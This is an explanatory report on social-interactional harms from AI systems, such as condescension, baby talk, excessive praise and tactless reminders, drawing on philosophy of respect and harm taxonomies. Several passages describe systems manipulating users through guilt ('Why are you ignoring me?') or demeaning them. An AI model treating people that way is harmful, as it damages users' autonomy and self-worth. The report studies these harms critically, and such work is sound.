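# Social-interactional harms from AI and automated systems: being disrespected, judged or offended by a machine

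## What is a social-interactional harm?

A social-interactional harm is a harm that comes from how an automated system treats a person, in one exchange or over several. The system may be a chatbot, a voice assistant, a self-checkout machine or an app that sends reminders. The harm can occur without physical injury, and even when everything the system tells the person is true.

Suppose a fitness app correctly tells a user, "You took 0 steps today!" and then adds, "Well done!" People congratulate each other on achievements, and there was no achievement here, so the user has to find another meaning in the praise. They might read it as sarcasm, with the app mocking them for being inactive. Or they might conclude that the app praises everyone whatever they do, so its warmth is a pretence. Both readings hurt someone who spent the day in bed with flu or who uses a wheelchair. Without "Well done!",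 the notification would give the same information without the insult, though a bare zero may still be unwelcome.

The example is a hypothetical case of passive aggression from *Designing Social Actors*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in computer science (Alberts, 2024), but real notifications come close to it. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) asked eleven smartphone users to log, for up to a week, every notification whose phrasing bothered them. One participant was proud of having just climbed a mountain for the first time, then read that they had achieved 73% of their step goal, a plain number that belittled the climb. Another person, in a survey for the same study, disliked an investing app that said "well done" and "good job" when they used it, because being praised for next to nothing made them feel like a child.

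### Where the term comes from

Alberts and colleagues used the phrase "social-interactional harms" for experiences such as feeling disrespected, judged or offended, and expected them to increase as more interfaces behave like social beings. Lize Alberts, Geoff Keeling and Amanda McCroskery developed the idea in a 2024 preprint written at Google Research, *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, and the thesis contains a fuller version. They look for harm at the level of interaction, in "the perceived implications of a speech act in a given social situation". A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, ordering or praising. The harm is damage to someone's wellbeing or self-image caused by how their treatment comes across in context, so a clumsy remark that does no such damage doesn't meet the definition.

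Their target was a standard that developers commonly apply to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. As Alberts summarises them, a helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently. An honest one gives accurate information and is open about its uncertainty and its own nature. A harmless one avoids toxic or discriminatory language and takes care with risky advice. The zero-steps message passes fairly easily, since it gives the correct count and contains no slur or dangerous suggestion. The user who winces at "Well done!" knows that nobody is pleased and so is not deceived, though a strict reader might still object that the phrase is dishonest because it feigns an attitude a program cannot have.

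Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery concluded that the three criteria apply to outputs and don't cover how a person is treated. An evaluator can read a prompt and its reply and find nothing wrong, because the offence depends on who received the reply, when, and what had happened before. This matters more when a system starts conversations unasked, or deals with the same person for months, than it did when people used language models to answer questions and chose the time and topic themselves.

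This criticism is a little unfair to the old standard. Askell and colleagues' idea of helpfulness already included asking follow-up questions so that the model could respond sensitively, and they allowed that culture and setting affect how the three values apply. Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises its answers against a written list of principles, has used lists that include being polite and socially acceptable. But developers mostly lacked a way to check manners over the course of a conversation, and later work supports the critics on this point. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) notes that most evaluations still rely on static or single-turn prompts. In its experiments with simulated users whose emotions unfolded in stages, chatbots generally stayed safe and polite but struggled to balance empathy with ethical guidance as the conversation went on. *LCAM*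 (2026), a conceptual framework for diagnosing failures in conversation, makes the related argument that harm often arises through the form and course of an interaction and not only through isolated wrong answers.

### Three classes of harm

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery sort the harms by how they reach the person. The examples below follow Alberts's version of their table.

| Class | Form | Example |
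|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Overt | A chatbot calls the user names |
| Direct harm | Covert | An assistant gives help that nobody needed, as if the user could not cope |
| Harmful influence on behaviour | Misleading | A system tells the user that a toxic plant is edible |
| Harmful influence on behaviour | Manipulating | An app asks, "Why are you ignoring me?" |
| Harm over a relationship | Cumulative | An agent keeps making a mistake that the user has taken care to correct |

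The most familiar slights are overt, such as slurs, expressions of hatred and tactless remarks about someone's weaknesses. Researchers who catalogue the harms of language models have concentrated on these, and Alberts complains that they almost completely overlook covert slights, where the wording is neutral or even friendly. A system can be dismissive, for instance by changing the subject when a user brings up something that matters to them. It can condescend, or treat an adult like a child through excessive flattery or pity. It can also act on an offensive assumption without stating it, as when it recommends fashion to a woman and science to a man. A covert slight doesn't imply a hidden motive. The designer of a cheerful message may have meant well, and an offer of help that irritates one user can be a relief to another who asked for it.

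Harmful influence acts indirectly, through what the interaction leads the person to think or do. False information is an obvious example. Alberts gives a subtler one, in which a user mentions a severe shellfish allergy, trusts the assistant to take it into account, and later gets an enthusiastic recommendation to try the lobster, which might be excellent advice for anyone else. Manipulation is also harmful influence because it steers people into things they would not otherwise have done.

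This report covers direct harm and harm that occurs over the course of a relationship. It covers influence on behaviour only where the means of influence is itself hurtful, as when an app makes someone feel guilty for neglecting it, whether or not they then open it.

Exchanges that are each too small to complain about can add up to harm over the course of a relationship. Suppose a user tells an assistant that their father has recently died, and they have what seems like a caring conversation. A week later, the assistant reminds the user that tomorrow is Father's Day and suggests gifts for their dad. In Alberts's analysis, the reminder spoils the earlier conversation because the assistant's sympathy now looks insincere. Harm can also build more slowly, as when someone loses confidence because an assistant corrects, manages and over-helps them a little every day.

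Those are thought experiments, and the 2024 taxonomy included no measurements of how often such things happen. Some figures are now available for companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of two such services, Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They looked for behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or that reduces the person's autonomy. They looked separately for relational harm, meaning bad experiences and consequences that arise within or through the relationship. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable relational harm appeared in twelve conversations (10.5%).

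The gap between 63.2% and 9.8% supports the worry about judging replies one at a time, because a reviewer who sampled single turns would usually find nothing. The 10.5% is not an estimate of how often companion chatbots slight their users. Relational harm here includes things like withdrawal from friends, which may have little to do with the chatbot treating anyone badly. The transcripts also came from volunteers and can't be used to establish what caused what.

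### Social actors and social cues

A door that sticks is annoying, but hardly anyone feels insulted by it. A system can offend people only if they experience it as something that addresses them and treats them in a certain way. A system that people experience this way is a social actor, whether or not it has a mind. According to Alberts, people are more likely to experience a system this way if its actions seem to originate with the system itself, and if they resemble what a human would do.

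In her example, a fitness watch buzzes to remind its wearer of their exercise goals just as they are about to bite into a pastry. The buzz can feel pointed, even though the wearer knows the timing is a coincidence. The watch could instead send a message, at the same moment and for the same goal, that greets the wearer by name, remarks that they have done no exercise today and adds that this makes the sender sad. With this message, someone appears to have noticed the wearer's behaviour and to mind it.

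The name, the use of the first person and the claim to be sad are social cues, humanlike features that invite a social response. Alberts and colleagues divide these cues into identity cues (a name, a face), non-verbal cues (an emotional tone of voice, a pause as if for thought) and verbal cues (human turns of phrase). Experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that people respond socially to computers even when the cues are slight. The response also depends on the person. Some people treat a stuffed animal as if it had feelings, while others will never treat even the most fluent chatbot that way.

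### How context changes what an utterance does

Pragmatics is the study of how context contributes to what people mean and do with words. It starts by distinguishing a sentence, whose meaning any speaker of the language can work out, from an utterance, which is what a particular speaker does with that sentence on a particular occasion. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to how people act by speaking. For example, someone who says "I resign" in the right circumstances resigns by saying it. People can also use the same words to do different things, as when they say "Well done!" to praise someone who has finished a marathon or to mock someone who has dropped a tray.

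Designers can't catch covert slights with a list of forbidden words, because the words themselves are inoffensive. The system also often lacks the fact that would have changed its message, just as the step counter had no information about the mountain. A tactful acquaintance might not have known about the mountain either, but could have asked how the day went before commenting on it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, applied pragmatics to language models before the 2024 paper did. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which are norms that cooperative speakers expect each other to follow, such as being truthful and relevant, and argued that good conversation also requires different ideals in different domains. Alberts accepts the approach but finds it incomplete, because norms for what an agent may say in science or medicine leave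 out how the person it is talking to experiences being spoken to.

### Face

The zero-steps message damages what linguists call face, the public self-image that a person wants others to uphold in conversation. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built a theory on it to explain why speakers of different languages phrase polite remarks so similarly. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) defines positive face as the desire to be liked, appreciated and accepted, and negative face as the desire to be independent and free from imposition. An act that puts either at risk is a face-threatening act. Sarcastic praise threatens positive face, while a command threatens negative face, so people soften it ("could you possibly..."). A phone message telling its owner to go to bed can threaten both, if the owner takes it as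 an order and a judgement on how they live.

Face is hard to apply to machines in one respect. It is the image a person presents to others, but most notifications reach someone who is alone. The only other party is the apparent sender, so the threat to face depends on the user experiencing the system as a social actor. This isn't necessary when a self-checkout machine announces a mistake aloud in a busy shop, because other people can hear it. Scholars also dispute how widely the theory applies. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, traces the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to a constant tension between universal claims and the habits of particular languages. Face is useful for naming what a slight attacks, but it doesn't measure how much a given phrase hurts in a particular place.

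### Basic psychological needs

Face explains why a remark stings at the time. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery turned to psychology to explain why a pattern of treatment might do lasting damage, and they base their proposed duties of respect on it. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) describes a theory of human motivation and wellbeing with three central needs: autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice; competence, the sense of being capable; and relatedness, the sense of being connected to other people and understood by them.

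According to the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Needs*, a desire is a basic need only if satisfying it is essential for wellbeing and frustrating it raises the risk of passivity, ill-being and defensiveness. Wanting compliments would not qualify. A slight may do more than annoy someone if it frustrates one of these needs. Unrequested help may undermine a person's sense of competence, nagging may undermine their autonomy, and an assistant that forgets a bereavement may undermine their sense of relatedness.

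They also set a high bar. Much of the theory's evidence concerns how people treat one another, in places such as classrooms and clinics, and a teacher who belittles a pupil every day has more influence over that pupil than a step counter has over its owner. One sarcastic-sounding notification is very unlikely to frustrate a basic need in the strict sense. A companion chatbot that someone confides in every evening could more plausibly do so.

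## How do these harms differ from informational and physical harms?

Suppose a voice assistant in the living room reminds Joan, a retired teacher, to take one lithium tablet every evening for bipolar disorder. Lithium is toxic at doses not far above the ones that help. The assistant could harm Joan in three ways when it tells her the dose.

The assistant could tell Joan to take four tablets instead of her usual one. This would be an informational harm, meaning harm from information that is false, missing or wrongly disclosed. If Joan checks the box and takes one tablet, little else happens. If she takes all four and falls ill, the informational harm has caused a physical one. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives wrong medical dosages as an example of how text can lead to injury, and adds that the information doesn't have to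 be strictly false. An assistant that gave Joan the right dose but left out a dangerous interaction with another drug could injure her too.

Or the assistant could announce, while friends are visiting, that it's time for Joan to take one lithium tablet. The dose is right, but her friends now know about a condition she had kept from them. This is still an informational harm, because the assistant disclosed something private. Weidinger and colleagues call such cases information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information.

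Or the assistant could wait until Joan is alone and say in a sing-song voice, "Time for our little tablet, sweetheart! Just one. Good girl!" The dose is right again and nobody else hears it, but the assistant is talking to Joan, who taught for forty years, as if she were a small child. This harm is social-interactional, and more accurate information would not prevent it. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) lists baby talk among the things an agent shouldn't use unless the user asks for it. The paper draws on the philosopher Adam Cureton's account of how people treat disabled adults, which includes a slow, high "baby voice" and insincere praise for ordinary achievements.

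An accuracy test that compares the assistant's dose with the prescription would catch the four tablets, possibly before anyone got hurt. The announcement and the baby talk would pass. To recognize the announcement as a disclosure, a tester would have to know who was in the room and what Joan had already told them. To judge whether the baby talk was condescending, they would have to listen to the voice as well as read the words, and preferably ask Joan, since some people like being called sweetheart.

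### How the harms compare

| | Informational harm | Physical harm | Social-interactional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it arise? | In what someone comes to believe or find out | In the body | In how the system treats the person |
| Is truth a defence? | Against a charge of misinforming, but not of wrongful disclosure | No, since accurate instructions can still injure | No |
| Who can tell that it happened? | Anyone who has the correct facts or knows what was private | Usually a doctor or a witness | Mainly the person concerned, though others can recognise open insults |
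| How much does it depend on context and person? | Moderately | Moderately, since bodies differ | Heavily |
| Does it build up? | It can, as when small disclosures add up to a profile | It can, as with a slight overdose every day | Often, and a single slight may be trivial |
| Does an apology or correction repair it? | A correction works if it arrives before anyone acts, but nobody can unhear a secret | No, the person needs treatment | Partly, if the behaviour then changes |

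Several of these differences are matters of degree. Facts also depend on context, since a dose of one tablet is right for Joan but might be wrong for her neighbour. However, Joan's dose can be checked against her prescription, while no document settles whether "sweetheart" is affectionate or insulting. Alberts and colleagues point out that even a derogatory word can be a term of endearment in the right situation.

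Social-interactional harms are harder to monitor than physical ones. A company that has only transcripts can't count humiliations the way a hospital can count overdoses. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that developers cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it may emerge over many conversations and depends strongly on the user's circumstances. The researchers instead look for AI behaviour that makes harm more likely. The person affected doesn't always recognise the harm either. If Joan slowly loses confidence in managing her own medicine, she may put it down to age.

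An apology can make a slight worse. One duty that Alberts and colleagues propose for agents is to say "sorry" only if they learn from the mistake. If Joan's assistant apologises for "Good girl!" on Monday and says it again on Tuesday, the apology starts to sound like another way of humouring her. Correcting a wrong dose doesn't depend on the assistant learning from its mistake. "Take one tablet, not four" works if Joan hears it in time, even if the assistant puts it clumsily.

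### Where the boundaries blur

The announcement in front of visitors probably harms Joan in two ways, by revealing her diagnosis and by embarrassing her. Weidinger and colleagues give a similarly mixed example, in which a language model correctly infers that someone has a severe illness and tells them without the support a healthcare professional would offer. They class this as an information hazard, but the patient would normally get the same information from a doctor, so much of the extra distress comes from how they are told.

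Alberts and colleagues define the category more broadly than the example of Joan suggests. Their table also includes manipulating users and misleading them, for example about a toxic plant or whether a task is finished. They include falsehoods because the damage depends partly on the relationship between the user and the agent. A user is more likely to believe an agent that is right 99% of the time. Weidinger and colleagues had used the same figure to argue that a model that is nearly always right may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it heavily.

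That explains why trust makes false information more dangerous, but it doesn't make the false information a slight. If every falsehood in a conversation counted as a social-interactional harm, the category would include most chatbot misinformation and no longer distinguish the cases that accuracy tests miss. It seems better to treat the toxic plant case as an informational harm that the user's trust made worse.

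Slights can also have material results. After a month of being told "Good girl!", Joan may switch the reminders off. If she then forgets her lithium and relapses, she suffers serious harm to her health even though the assistant never gave her a wrong dose. This is plausible because the psychological research behind the proposed duties links unmet basic psychological needs to less willingness to take part in activities. The research doesn't establish how often people abandon a useful system because of how it talks to them.

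Technical failures can also feel like slights. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of speech recognition that found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. A tester can count those errors without asking anyone how they feel. But the paper also quotes a user of voice technology who said "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak". That person also took the errors as a sign of whom the product was for.

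Although these harms overlap a great deal, separating them is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues make this argument about privacy. A user may feel the same violation whether a model repeats a private fact from its training data or infers it, but developers have to prevent the two in different ways. The developers of Joan's system could prevent the overdose by checking each dose against her prescription, and the disclosure by sending the reminder to her phone, but neither change would stop the system from using baby talk with her.

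### The place of these harms in earlier taxonomies

Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas. The wrong dose belongs under misinformation and the announcement under information hazards. The baby talk has no obvious place, even in the area titled "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", which covers people trusting a humanlike system too much, systems coaxing out private information, and assistants reinforcing stereotypes. In one invented example, a man asks an assistant called Jannine to book dinner and it replies that his wish is its command. The concern is what this reply implies about women, and the assistant does not mistreat the man himself.

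Their closest entry is toxic language, which often includes insults and demeaning remarks. They recognise that offence depends on context, and give the example of "queer", a longtime slur that the LGBT+ community has reclaimed. They don't discuss polite words that belittle someone, which is understandable because they finished the work in summer 2021, when most chatbots and voice assistants did not yet run on large language models.

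Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five types of harm. Two of them, allocative harm (the unfair distribution of resources and opportunities) and harm to society as a whole, have little to do with manners. The other three are closer:

- Representational harm reinforces unjust hierarchies between social groups. It includes demeaning a group by casting it as "lower status and less deserving of respect".
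- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups, as in the speech recognition study. It includes the alienation people feel while using such a system.
- Interpersonal harm occurs when a system damages relations between people or communities. It includes loss of control, violence, violations of privacy and reduced wellbeing, and loss of dignity comes under the last of these.

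Some of their examples would easily count as social-interactional harms. A photo recommender showed one person a picture of their dead mother, which distracted them for the rest of the working day. Someone else kept getting adverts for maternity clothes and had no way to tell the app about a miscarriage. In both cases the content was harmless in itself, but showing it to that person was tactless.

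Shelby and colleagues' scheme includes respect and dignity but has no separate category for harm that a system does as a party to a conversation. Demeaning harms concern groups, and interpersonal harms mostly concern systems that affect relations between people. Alberts and colleagues also say that Shelby and colleagues locate harm in language itself. That is too strong, since Shelby and colleagues describe harm as the joint result of design decisions, norms and power, and warn that their categories overlap.

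Whether the assistant's baby talk demeans Joan depends on why the assistant uses it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does in saying something from the effects of saying it, and they count only the effects as harms. Talking down to Joan is the act, and her humiliation is an effect. The distinction is useful because researchers can agree that an assistant was condescending while disagreeing about whether it harmed anyone. But Corvi and colleagues are concerned with fairness, and they define a demeaning act as one that disempowers a social group, or a person because they belong to it. If the assistant switches to baby talk whenever it hears an elderly voice, it arguably demeans Joan as an older person. If it talks that way to every customer regardless of age, the definition doesn't apply, though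 many customers will still feel insulted.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that most covered observable behaviour, such as stereotyping or violence, but left out what happens in people's minds. They proposed adding changes in thought, feeling and emotion, which comes closer to describing what a slight does to someone. In their example, an algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still rates them suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money but may come to think less of themselves.

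This closely resembles a social-interactional harm. But Chien and Danks base representational harm on how people picture particular groups, and their own example fits that poorly because the applicant's group plays no part in it. Without the requirement about groups, their account of the effects would apply well to Joan.

### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

Newer general schemes have mostly not filled this gap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks, and its March 2026 version draws 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a public guide to the database, describes seven domains and 24 subdomains. None of the descriptions mentions disrespect, condescension or loss of dignity. The nearest subdomains cover toxic content, unequal performance that alienates users, and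 overreliance. No subdomain is specifically for people whom an AI system talks down to, although one covers the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient, a subject that appears in 3% of the frameworks. The headings are broad, so individual risks within them may still describe insults.

Lists that researchers use to check conversations show a similar pattern. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension in which a second language model reviews each chatbot reply for fourteen kinds of problem. The list includes flattery and toxic content but not condescension or disrespect, although the reviewing model can also answer "other". Akpinar and colleagues look for eight risky behaviours, including claims to have emotions and promises of unconditional agreement, but not insults or condescension. They say their list isn't exhaustive, and the gaps may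 be partly due to their rule that each behaviour must be measurable from a single reply. A remark like "Good girl!" might meet that rule, but a pattern of unnecessary help over a month would not. Taxonomies of companion chatbots go further, and the one in *From Reliance to Overreliance* includes violations of a user's limits and damage to how users see themselves.

The gap probably comes partly from how researchers compile general lists. Slattery and colleagues took their risks from earlier frameworks, so a harm missing from those frameworks is likely to be missing from their list too. Shelby and colleagues included "representational harm" and "allocative harm" among their search terms, which favoured work that already used those categories. They acknowledged that scholars may not yet have recognised many types of harm.

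Another, more defensible reason to leave slights out is that people use these lists to decide what to test, and a list of every possible irritation would be hard to use. Joan's developers should check for overdoses before they worry about endearments, but they would also want to know if the endearments were making her switch off the reminders.

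## Can a machine disrespect anyone, and is feeling offended a harm?

A sceptic about social-interactional harms could argue that feeling offended is unpleasant but not harmful, or that a program can't disrespect anyone because it has no attitude towards them. These objections are independent, because harm can occur without disrespect, as when a falling branch injures a walker, and someone can despise a colleague for years without harming them.

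### Is offence a harm?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that feeling offended usually isn't a harm. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he understood harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as their health or property. Offence is a disliked state of mind, such as disgust, irritation, embarrassment, shame or boredom (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others*, 2023). Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, explain that a harm reduces a person's opportunities to live well, as a broken arm does. An offence normally passes, in Feinberg's words, "leaving us as whole and undamaged as we were before".

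Feinberg hadn't always drawn the line there. In 1973 he had called offence a kind of harm, though one too trivial to justify coercion.

In 1985, Feinberg asked what the state may punish. John Stuart Mill had allowed it to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and Feinberg argued that serious offence could sometimes be a good enough reason too. He asked readers to imagine a bus ride in 31 variations, in which other passengers scratch their nails on a tablet, have sex or smash a corpse's face. Nobody else on the bus suffers a setback to their interests, but they can't read or think in peace. Feinberg compared such behaviour to the nuisance of a noisy neighbour. In a passage that Simpson quotes in *Regulating offense, nurturing offense*, he describes offensive acts as "unwelcome demands on one's attention". That description also fits repeated phone notifications that reproach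 the user.

To judge how serious an offence is, Feinberg considers how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people would react that way. An offence counts for less if people can easily avoid it, have chosen to expose themselves to it or are unusually sensitive. He weighs the seriousness of the offence against the value of the behaviour to the person doing it and to society. He also considers whether that person could do it less offensively and whether they act out of spite.

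The table applies these tests to two invented cases. In one, a language-learning app writes "You let yourself down again" every evening for a month. In the other, a bank's chatbot calls a customer an idiot for asking how interest works.

| Test | Nagging app | Chatbot's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration | Mild each time, but it recurs every evening | Sharp and brief, though the customer may dwell on it |
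| Extent | Many users would mind, but some want a push | Almost any customer would mind |
| Avoidability | Easy to avoid if the user can turn the messages off | Hard to avoid, since the customer finds the insult by reading it |
| Consent | The user may have agreed to reminders, but probably not to reproaches | None, unless the customer asked the chatbot to be rude |
| Unusual sensitivity | Discounts a user who can't stand any reminder | Makes little difference |
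| Value and alternatives | Reminders are useful, but the app could word them more kindly | The insult has no value, and the chatbot could simply answer |

The app is a minor nuisance on these tests. Feinberg took a similar view of swearing on the radio. According to Stanley Brubaker's 1986 review of the book, he called it a "mosquito bite" that listeners could end by switching off. The app would be more serious if the user's employer required it, because the user couldn't delete it. The chatbot's insult is more serious than the app on almost every test, but still much less serious than what happens on the bus. A company should fix it, but hardly anyone would want a prosecution.

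Offence can also lead to harm. Simester and von Hirsch describe several ways this can happen, and two of them apply well to automated systems. Insults can wear down a person's confidence or self-esteem, which makes their life worse even after the insults stop. People can also lose something by trying to avoid offence. A passenger who expects to find couples having sex on the bus may stop taking it and lose a useful way to travel. Similarly, a customer who dreads the bank's chatbot may put off asking about a loan until the loan has become expensive.

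Alberts and colleagues follow other researchers on language models in using "harm" for any adverse effect on a person, including a psychological one. By that definition, an evening spoiled by an app's remark is a small harm, while Feinberg would call it an offence. The disagreement is mostly about a word, and becomes substantive only if somebody uses "harm" to make a spoiled evening sound as serious as a lost livelihood.

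### Why dislike is not enough

Simester and von Hirsch think that Feinberg's account of offence is incomplete. They argue that offensive behaviour has to wrong someone, by failing to treat them with due consideration and respect. If one man wears a garish orange tie and another can't bear the sight of it, the wearer has done nothing wrong. The objector needs a further reason to complain, for instance that this is his own birthday party and the wearer knows how much he hates orange. Simester and von Hirsch also point out that an insult is still an insult if its target laughs it off without any distress.

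This makes the case against machines harder to answer. An app can irritate someone, as a tie can, but it seems an app would have to be capable of disrespect to wrong someone by insulting them.

### What respect requires

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) that everybody can deserve respect equally even though some people have earned more of it than others, because these are different kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's merits, such as their honesty or their skill at tennis, and people deserve it in different degrees. Recognition respect means treating someone in a way that gives proper weight to some fact about them. The fact that matters most here is that they are a person, which is equally true of everyone.

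A chess program that marks a beginner's move as a blunder denies them appraisal respect, and it may be right to do so. A program that explains how a knight moves to someone who has just beaten it fails to show recognition respect. Excessive praise can get both kinds of respect wrong. A step counter that displays "Well done!" for zero steps expresses a good opinion the user hasn't earned and treats them as someone who needs humouring.

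Recognition respect is a way of deliberating, and a step counter doesn't deliberate. A chatbot is a less clear case. If its developers instruct it to treat users as capable adults, the instruction affects what it writes, and one could call that giving weight to the fact that users are adults. But most people would expect more from someone who respected them, probably including some awareness that they exist.

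P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests why the missing attitude matters. It discusses what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me a reason to resent them. We also suspend resentment towards those from whom we can't expect proper regard, such as very young children. We then take what he called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage them or protect ourselves.

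A machine seems to belong permanently in this last group. People tend to feel less outrage at an algorithm than at a person who does the same thing. Simpson's distinction between raw and processed offence may be relevant. Raw offence is the immediate recoil from something unpleasant, while processed offence comes from replaying the event and stewing over what it meant. Someone who remembers that nobody meant the chatbot's insult might still flinch at it but have less to stew over.

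In *Respectful Things*, a 2018 paper on smart devices, Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues distinguish having respect from showing it. A device may have no regard for anyone and still behave as a respectful person would, or it may be obtuse and intrusive. They agree that it would make no sense to feel betrayed by an alarm clock that failed to ring, and they mention a traditional view that animals may love or fear us but only people can respect or disrespect us. But they add that users do hold a device responsible in a way, by getting rid of it when it fails to respect them.

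### Whose disrespect is it?

Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chatbot for a larger size, and it suggests that they lose weight instead. Babushkina (2022) would look to the people behind the chatbot, arguing in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?* that a robot cannot respect anyone but can be respectful. For that, principles must govern the robot's actions, and those principles must reflect respect for persons on the part of the humans who design, introduce and operate it. Respect for persons is a commitment to what makes someone a person, including their intellect, autonomy and the rationality of their reactive attitudes. As Alberts and colleagues read this account, robots can be disrespectful only as mediators, by revealing people's attitudes.

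This works well if the shop's managers wrote the reply. In that case, they insulted the customer, and the chatbot delivered the insult as a letter would. It also gives the customer's resentment a proper target: people who can apologise and change the system.

Alberts and colleagues object that language models produce new sentences that their designers can't fully control, so perhaps nobody wrote the reply. They add that users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. The customer at the clothing shop may be just as humiliated even if every employee would have been horrified by the reply. Alberts and colleagues therefore maintain that how a user feels treated by a system "carries its own moral weight", whether or not the system can intend offence. They describe their approach as more behavioural than cognitive.

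Babushkina's account has more room for accidents than this criticism suggests. People blame each other for carelessness as well as for malice. A shop shows a lack of regard for its customers if it lets a chatbot talk to thousands of them about their bodies without first checking what it says, even if the shop wishes them well. But if a company has tested its system thoroughly and a rare reply still hurts someone, it is harder to find anyone careless. In that case, it seems that the company should put right what the customer has suffered, but that nobody has disrespected them in the full sense.

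Babushkina's account is mostly useful for deciding whom to blame. A designer who wants to know which replies to prevent will get more from Alberts and colleagues.

### Respect as a lens

*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) treats respect as something enacted in behaviour, so a device can take part in it without having a person's moral capacities. An investigator can then look for disrespect in how the device treats the user, how the designer treats the user through the device, or how the organisation treats its customers, without having to choose only one. If a self-checkout machine loudly accuses a shopper of failing to scan an item, the announcement may be humiliating, the designer may have ignored quieter options, and the shop may have left nobody nearby to help.

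By a lens they mean a way to notice problems that principles such as fairness and safety can miss. A system could treat everyone equally and treat them all badly. They collect more than a dozen conceptions of respect, including these:

- Directive respect means complying with a rule or a stated preference. An app shows it by staying silent after the user turns off notifications.
- Care respect, which comes from the philosopher Robin Dillon, means responding to someone's particular needs and promoting their wellbeing.
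- Ascribed agency means giving people the room to act skilfully and independently. An app that forces an experienced user through a tutorial denies them this.

The last of these helps explain why kindness can offend. Offering an older person a seat on a bus is considerate, but it may imply that they can't stand. Seymour and colleagues make a similar point about Gmail's suggested replies, which save the user time but leave less room to write something personal.

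Different kinds of respect can also conflict. If someone tells a health app to stop reminding them about their blood pressure, respect for their autonomy is a reason to stop. Care respect might be a reason to send another reminder, although Seymour and colleagues note that its defenders don't support paternalism as such. Alberts and colleagues object that a concept with so many meanings leaves too much open, including how to weigh those meanings against each other, and doesn't explain why a given kind of treatment is wrong.

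### From psychological needs to duties

Alberts and colleagues use "respect" to mean the recognition that everyone is due as a person. Philosophers have often based this on the inherent dignity or worth of human beings. Kant, for instance, held that people should always treat each other as ends and never merely as means. Alberts and colleagues find such foundations too contentious and prefer to rely on the measurable effects of disrespectful treatment on people.

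Alberts and colleagues notice that several traditions give similar advice. Kantian ethics emphasises people's ability to make their own choices. Disabled adults often complain that others treat them as less capable than they are. Person-centred care, an approach used in medicine and therapy, asks professionals to understand patients without judging them and to involve them in decisions. Psychologists have found that people do worse when their basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness go unmet. Alberts and colleagues infer that respecting someone largely means supporting these needs, and they derive duties for conversational agents from this idea.

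| What the agent should affirm | Examples of duties |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Don't manipulate the user. Don't act on their behalf without permission. Let them negotiate how the agent talks to them and helps them. |
| Competence | Wait for the user to request extra help. Explain what could affect their choices. Let them use the dialect they feel most proficient in. |
| Self-worth | Remember sensitive subjects so as not to upset the user later. Don't brush off their requests. Give every user the same individual attention. |

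The duties are easier to apply than a general instruction to be respectful. The chatbot in the clothing shop broke at least one of them when it dismissed a request for a larger size. The duties can also conflict. If a user is about to send their savings to a fraudster, an agent that waits to be asked for help fails to explain something that could affect their choice. Remembering sensitive subjects means storing them, which the user may not want. Alberts and colleagues suggest keeping only what would do the most harm if the agent forgot it. They offer the duties more as prompts for thought than as strict rules.

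The psychology also supports some duties better than others. Autonomy and competence appear on both lists, but the third need is relatedness, or connection to others, while the third duty is to affirm self-worth. The two are related, since someone who is constantly ignored will probably feel both lonely and worthless, but evidence that people need connection doesn't show that they need a chatbot to take them seriously.

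### Does the most easily offended person set the standard?

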